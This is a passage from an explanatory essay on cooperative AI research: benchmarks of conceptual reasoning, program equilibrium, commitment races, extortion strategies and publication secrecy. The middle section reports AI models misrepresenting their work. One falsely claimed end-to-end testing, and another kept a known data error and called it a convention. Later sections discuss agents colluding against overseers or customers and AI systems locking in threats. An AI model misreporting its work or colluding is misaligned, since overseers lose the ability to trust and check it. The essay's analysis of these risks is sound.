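One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It goes that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts rated the objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4 rated it at 0.9. The better objection is that the second premise introduces the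 moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

Scores on this dataset closely followed models' general capabilities, but letting a model reason before it answered usually didn't help. On DTBench, though, extra computation improved the answers.

Newer models do better. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments (60 per cent of the score), a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent (20 per cent), and DTBench (20 per cent). In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91, because experts don't agree perfectly on the ratings. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the ceiling on the argument dataset in about a year. If so,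 the Center's complaint could soon be out of date. However, a model that can tell a good objection from a bad one may still be unable to come up with a new theory.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing a benchmark to track which SPI research tasks AI systems can do. It wants to know which tasks it can hand over completely, and at which steps of the others a person should check the work. For now, it plans to use the benchmark internally instead of sharing it with AI companies as a training target, because progress on conceptual reasoning in general could be dual-use. Training a model to do well on the benchmark might improve its reasoning about SPIs, but also its ability to argue and plan for any purpose.

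Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, built a similar tool, the index, in collaboration with Anthropic because they want developers to improve conceptual reasoning selectively. They think it matters a great deal how early AI systems become able to help with governance, alignment and avoiding failures of cooperation, relative to when they acquire dangerous abilities. Their main dataset isn't public either, but Epoch AI notes that people can request access.

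The two groups disagree less than this suggests, since the Center also wants to collect cases in which models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, and is considering sharing them with companies' safety teams. Correcting a specific mistake probably improves a model's general reasoning less than training it to do research does. Conceptual scores are closely related to general capabilities, which supports the Center's caution, but a developer might still be able to improve one without the other.

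### Proofs as training rewards

Research on program equilibrium is easier to automate because a computer can check its theorems. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in a language called Lean, which they see as a possible source of rewards for training agents that find proofs. A developer would give a model a statement to prove, use Lean to check the proof, and reward the model if the proof passed. The rewards would make the model more likely to produce similar proofs, and no person would have to grade them.

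Duclaux and colleagues expect to need more automated proof search before they can analyse games more realistic than theirs. Language-model agents wrote most of their code, so AI systems are already doing some of the research in this part of the field. Training a model to prove theorems about programs like FairBot and DupocBot could also help more directly with building agents, because the model would practise a skill those programs need, proving how other programs will behave. But most real agents are neural networks, and proofs about ten-line programs may be poor preparation for reasoning about them.

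Lean checks only that a proof follows from its definitions. It can't check whether a probability distribution over eight small programs is a good model of what one company's agent knows about another's. Cooper and colleagues give almost the same example of a conceptual question, which is whether a formal definition captures the intuitive idea behind it. An AI system that gets very good at proofs could therefore prove many theorems from definitions that don't capture the intended idea.

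### How much of the research AI systems can do

Companies' own reports suggest that AI systems can do a growing share of research under supervision. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at AI research and development, though it was improving at the expected rate. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

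Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and models have improved since. But the result fits the pattern in the tests above, where models do well when they can check their work and worse when they have to judge what is worth doing or what a result means.

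The examples in Anthropic's report support the same conclusion. In one, Claude falsely claimed to have tested its work from end to end. In another, Mythos 5 was adding a median to a script that analysed people's ages when it noticed that the script counted missing ages as zero. It told the user that this distorted the figures, but kept the error and called it a convention. A researcher who used such a system to measure how often SPIs exist in random games would have to check its choices carefully.

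Building an agent from a paper is mainly engineering. Someone who wants to put Oesterheld's simulation program or a token game into an agent doesn't need a new theory, because the papers already contain the procedure. A coding model can write the code, run it against other programs and fix the errors, much as o4-mini did in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. AI systems therefore probably shorten the step from a published idea to a prototype more than the step from a vague question to a new idea.

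### Why good and bad uses speed up together

A model that has learned how agents make commitments can use this knowledge to cooperate on condition that the other side does, or to bind itself to an excessive demand. Similarly, a coding assistant that can build a program that keeps a promise can also build one that carries out a threat, and anyone can ask for either. AI companies can refuse some requests, but their current filters aren't designed for this case. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards against requests that would speed up frontier AI development narrowly target work such as pretraining pipelines and AI chip design, so a request for a bargaining agent would probably pass.

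A shorter path thus raises the probability of both kinds of use. If it raises them in proportion, it increases a result's net benefit or net harm without turning one into the other.

For a while, AI systems may be good at turning published theory into agents but poor at inventing theory. A publication makes the most difference during that period, because others can use its ideas quickly and would not have found them themselves. Later, AI systems might produce the same ideas unaided, and a publication would then add little.

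Learning from text may help cooperation because many methods help only if both sides adopt them, and developers who train on the same public text may all end up with models that know the same method. One side is then less likely to adopt it alone. But knowing a method isn't enough to use it. Two companies' agents can't play a token game unless each company can verify that the other will honour the result, and AI systems can't remove the need for the companies to agree to such checks.

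## Which abilities the theory would improve, and when to withhold results

Whether faster uptake is good or bad depends on what the theory makes agents better at. Research on cooperation would add little to an agent's coding or mathematics, so its main side effect, if any, is probably to improve strategic capabilities. Such improvements could still be harmful. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others to be dual-use. The ability to punish, for example, helps a group uphold its norms, but an extortionist needs it too. The Foundation adds that a misaligned AI system would be much more dangerous with such influence, and it urges great care in advancing these capabilities until people are confident of solving alignment.

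### Promises and threats

A conditional promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a threat to go straight in Chicken both work only if the other player can verify the commitment. Players who submit programs that can read each other's code can verify both, so readable code supports threats as well as cooperation. In Chicken, for example, if the first driver's program always goes straight, a program that reads it does best to swerve, and the first driver gets the higher payoff.

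However, the two uses rely on somewhat different research. To make the threat, a driver needs only a program that others can read, but to make the conditional promise, she needs one that can also read its counterpart and draw the right conclusion. The work on Löb's theorem and simulation addresses this second problem. The proof that two FairBots cooperate wouldn't help her make the threat, but an easy way to prove to strangers that the code she shows is the code she runs would. Research on verification is therefore more clearly dual-use than theorems about what programs do once everyone can read them.

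Verification can also prevent threats. A country that monitors its rival may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But the rival has less reason to build one as a bargaining tool if nobody can see it. Human societies deal with this partly by choosing which commitments to enforce. Courts enforce contracts, but the law doesn't normally let someone arrange to go to prison if he fails to carry out a threat. The owner of a platform on which AI agents trade could similarly enforce contracts but not commitments to carry out threats.

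### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, throwing away the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver hasn't already done so. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, warns that this could push AI systems to commit before they have thought enough. He considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they care more about their reputation. Among agents like this, whoever commits first can largely control the others. The order depends on which commitments each agent has learned about before making its own, not on clock time.

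This could happen to the two AIs in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, which may each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. Some invented payoffs show why they might take the risk. Suppose the resource is worth 100. If neither AI locks in a demand, they get 50 each. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If both do, they fight and get nothing. Let p be the probability that the other AI locks in its demand. The expected payoffs are then

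- 60(1 − p) for locking in, and
- 50(1 − p) + 40p = 50 − 10p for holding back.

Locking in is better whenever p is below 0.2. If each AI locks in with probability 0.2, neither has a reason to change. They then fight 4 per cent of the time, and each gets 48 on average, less than the 50 they would get if neither could commit. If the AIs misjudge each other, and each is confident that the other will hold back, both lock in and get nothing.

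Good intentions may not prevent this. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war. In the earlier example of dividing one unit of a good, these two solutions differed by less than 5 per cent of the good.

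Kokotajlo argues that intelligent systems might not avoid this problem even if they foresaw it. They would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier, so they might decide when they are less wise than they will later become. People seldom carry out devastating threats, but he answers that they find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system may only need to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, which was harmless only because she couldn't commit to it. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority restrains them.

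Kokotajlo describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and he offers no formal model or experiment. His argument also depends on agents giving in to threats. An agent that refuses on principle to pay blackmailers, as functional decision theory recommends, gives others less reason to threaten it. But such a principle is itself a commitment, and the war in his example starts because two agents with principles disagree about what counts as bullying. A mandatory waiting period might help in some cases. Each agent would announce its commitment, read the others' announcements, and then decide whether to make its own binding. This could start a new race over the final decision, so the rules would have to cover that stage too.

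### Extortion in the repeated game

Scientists have long used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to explain how cooperation arises. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found something less welcome in it, which they published as *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*. They proved that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. In particular, she can make sure that she gains three times as much as he does, relative to the payoff of 1 that each would get from mutual defection. If her average payoff is s₁ and his is s₂, then

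s₁ − 1 = 3(s₂ − 1).

Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate. The extortioner doesn't need to read any code or make any announcement. She only has to remember the last round and choose her next move at random with the right probability:

| Her last move, his last move | Payoffs | (Her payoff − 1) − 3 × (his payoff − 1) | Probability that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
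| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The strategy works because, in a long game, she must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as she switches back. She switches to defecting with probability 4/26 after the first outcome and 13/26 after the second. She switches to cooperating with probability 7/26 after the third and 0 after the fourth. Apart from the signs, these probabilities are the numbers in the third column divided by 26. If the two kinds of switch balance, the third column averages zero over the whole game, which is the relation she wanted.

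If the opponent always cooperates, he gets 1.91 on average and the extortioner gets 3.73. He can hold her to 1 by always defecting, but then he also gets only 1. An opponent who simply adjusts his play to raise his own payoff will therefore end up cooperating fully, even though each improvement raises the extortioner's payoff by three times as much as his.

Later work showed that extortion succeeds less often than the paper's title suggests. In *Evolutionary Instability of Zero-Determinant Strategies Demonstrates That Winning Is Not Everything* (2013), Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found that extortion is not stable in an evolving population, because two extortioners who meet soon defect forever and get 1 each. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in *From Extortion to Generosity* (2013) that generous strategies from the same mathematical family do better in large populations. A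 generous player accepts a smaller share than her opponent when cooperation is incomplete. In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski matched people with extortionate or generous computer players. The extortioners outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners even when refusing cost them money.

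Adami and Hintze also found an exception: extortion could be stable if extortioners recognised each other, though the researchers expected opponents to evolve ways around this. The exception matters more for software than for animals or people, because programs that read code can easily recognise each other. A program could cooperate with exact copies of itself, as CliqueBot does, and extort all other programs. Combining these two results from research on cooperation would help an exploiter more than either does alone. However, opponents that can read code can defend themselves by identifying the extortioner and refusing to cooperate.

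### When others pay for cooperation

Cooperation that works as intended can still harm people outside the game. Suppose two shops let AI agents set their prices. Both shops earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a program that secures mutual cooperation keeps prices high at the customers' expense. The same problem arises when a company uses one agent to check another's work, because the checker may cooperate with the agent it is supposed to report.

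The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. A theorem about two players can't provide that distinction, because the people whom collusion harms don't appear in the game. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) have the same limitation, since they protect only the players. If two companies agree to replace a ruinous price war with a simulated one, both are better off, but their customers lose the low prices.

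The theory can also help people prevent collusion. For example, a designer could use Duclaux and colleagues' results on transparency to estimate how much agents must know about each other before cooperation spreads, and so how much to conceal from agents that are supposed to compete. An agent trying to collude could use the same results to decide what to reveal, so the theory is dual-use in this case even though it doesn't involve threats.

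### Improvements that leave demands unchanged

SPIs are the part of the theory most likely to avoid these dangers. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, attempts to reduce conflict can backfire by leading the parties to demand more, which makes conflict more likely, or by leading one party to demand less, which makes that party easier to exploit. Some SPIs should do neither, because they keep each party's demands the same and change only the consequences of a clash.

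For example, suppose two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. System A demands a 50 per cent share and system B demands 80 per cent. Without an SPI, B responds to the clash by setting off a doomsday device. If both systems use suitable renegotiation programs, they still make the same demands, but after the clash both try to seize control without using such a device. This outcome is still bad, but it is better for both systems. The clash is no more likely than before, and neither system has weakened its bargaining position. The Center also thinks that a misaligned AI assistant would have no clear reason to sabotage research on SPIs, since they are designed to benefit every party.

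The argument assumes all else is equal, so it fails if B demands more because it expects the SPI to soften a clash. It also relies on the assumptions behind renegotiation programs (simultaneous commitments, verifiable counterfactuals and no punishment for taking part). With surrogate goals, demands may rise slightly even in the ideal case, because a threat against the surrogate is slightly easier to carry out than one against the original target.

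Even if all these assumptions hold, an SPI may depend on tools that have other uses. Renegotiation programs need credible commitments and readable code. A developer who builds these tools for SPIs also makes it easier for an agent to lock in an excessive demand. So it may be safe to spread the idea of an SPI but not some of the technology it needs.

### Deciding case by case

The Cooperative AI Foundation advises researchers to err on the side of caution when weighing the risk of a new research direction or publication, and to consult colleagues who care about safety. Students in its online course practice this by revisiting the papers on the syllabus, looking for possible harm from each, and considering which research problems would be better to solve later.

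The course also assigns the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 research agenda, including a short section on the downsides of studying cooperation failures. The Center worries that a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. It also worries that people might apply idealized models of rationality naively, as some critics think happened in Cold War strategy. The Center treats these dangers as a subject for research and does not propose a rule about secrecy. Elsewhere in the agenda, it proposes studying how formal work has influenced important decisions.

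Withholding a result may keep it from someone who would use it to make threats. But if the danger is instead that people trust a simple model too much, secrecy could make matters worse, because fewer critics would see the model and point out what it leaves out. The Center now decides separately for each piece of work. For instance, it has published its agenda on SPIs but plans to keep its benchmark internal for now.

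### MIRI's experiment with secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went much further. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. AI researchers routinely post their papers online before peer review, and in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to the question of how openly to discuss potentially dangerous work.

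MIRI had earlier published the work on FairBot and counted robust cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma among its contributions. Its secret projects, by contrast, involved building software and looking for new foundations for optimization, so they were not strictly conceptual research. But MIRI worried mainly about concepts. It wanted to become less confused about alignment, and it could not predict which other ideas a clearer understanding might lead to.

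Soares explained this with two comparisons. The first was to interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. This guarantees that errors stay within known limits, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, Soares thought it should share them as widely as possible. The second was to probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the development of machine learning. If the insights were like that, publishing them might do harm. Soares thought the danger was smaller if very advanced AI was already close, since new concepts would then have little time to influence other research.

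MIRI also had more ordinary reasons for withholding results. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares thought other researchers would gain little from them. Some MIRI researchers had noticed they were avoiding promising lines of thought because they hadn't yet worked out whether the results would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely in meetings where everyone knew the discussion would stay private. The new policy let them develop an idea before assessing its danger.

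MIRI expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism and raise money, and outsiders would learn less from its work. The longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether this was because of how MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still secret by default, though it had published some new theoretical work. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and in 2024 MIRI's leadership parted ways with the team that continued its older theoretical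 research.

Outsiders have complained about some of the drawbacks that MIRI predicted. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter thought that withholding most of the work was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, replied that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason MIRI didn't publish full lists of its outputs and budgets. He still thought the research push had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* adds that in some research areas, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or why that failed, so others may repeat the same mistakes.

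This history can't show whether secrecy prevented any harm, because a failed project may have had nothing dangerous to reveal. It also doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. Functional decision theory, which MIRI published, is a more informative case. In 2018 Soares remarked that machine learning researchers were not using it and that nobody had meant them to. But by 2026 a leading commercial model was applying it to a strategic situation, the threat in the blackmail problem.

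Secrecy by default is also a poor policy for some results about cooperation. Two companies can't use an SPI if only one of them has heard of it. Publication may even reduce the harm from extortion strategies, because a player who recognises one can refuse to cooperate. The case for withholding is stronger for a method that one party can use alone and that still works when everyone knows about it. An easy way to make irrevocable commitments would be an example, because a target who understands the method has more reason to believe a threat that relies on it.
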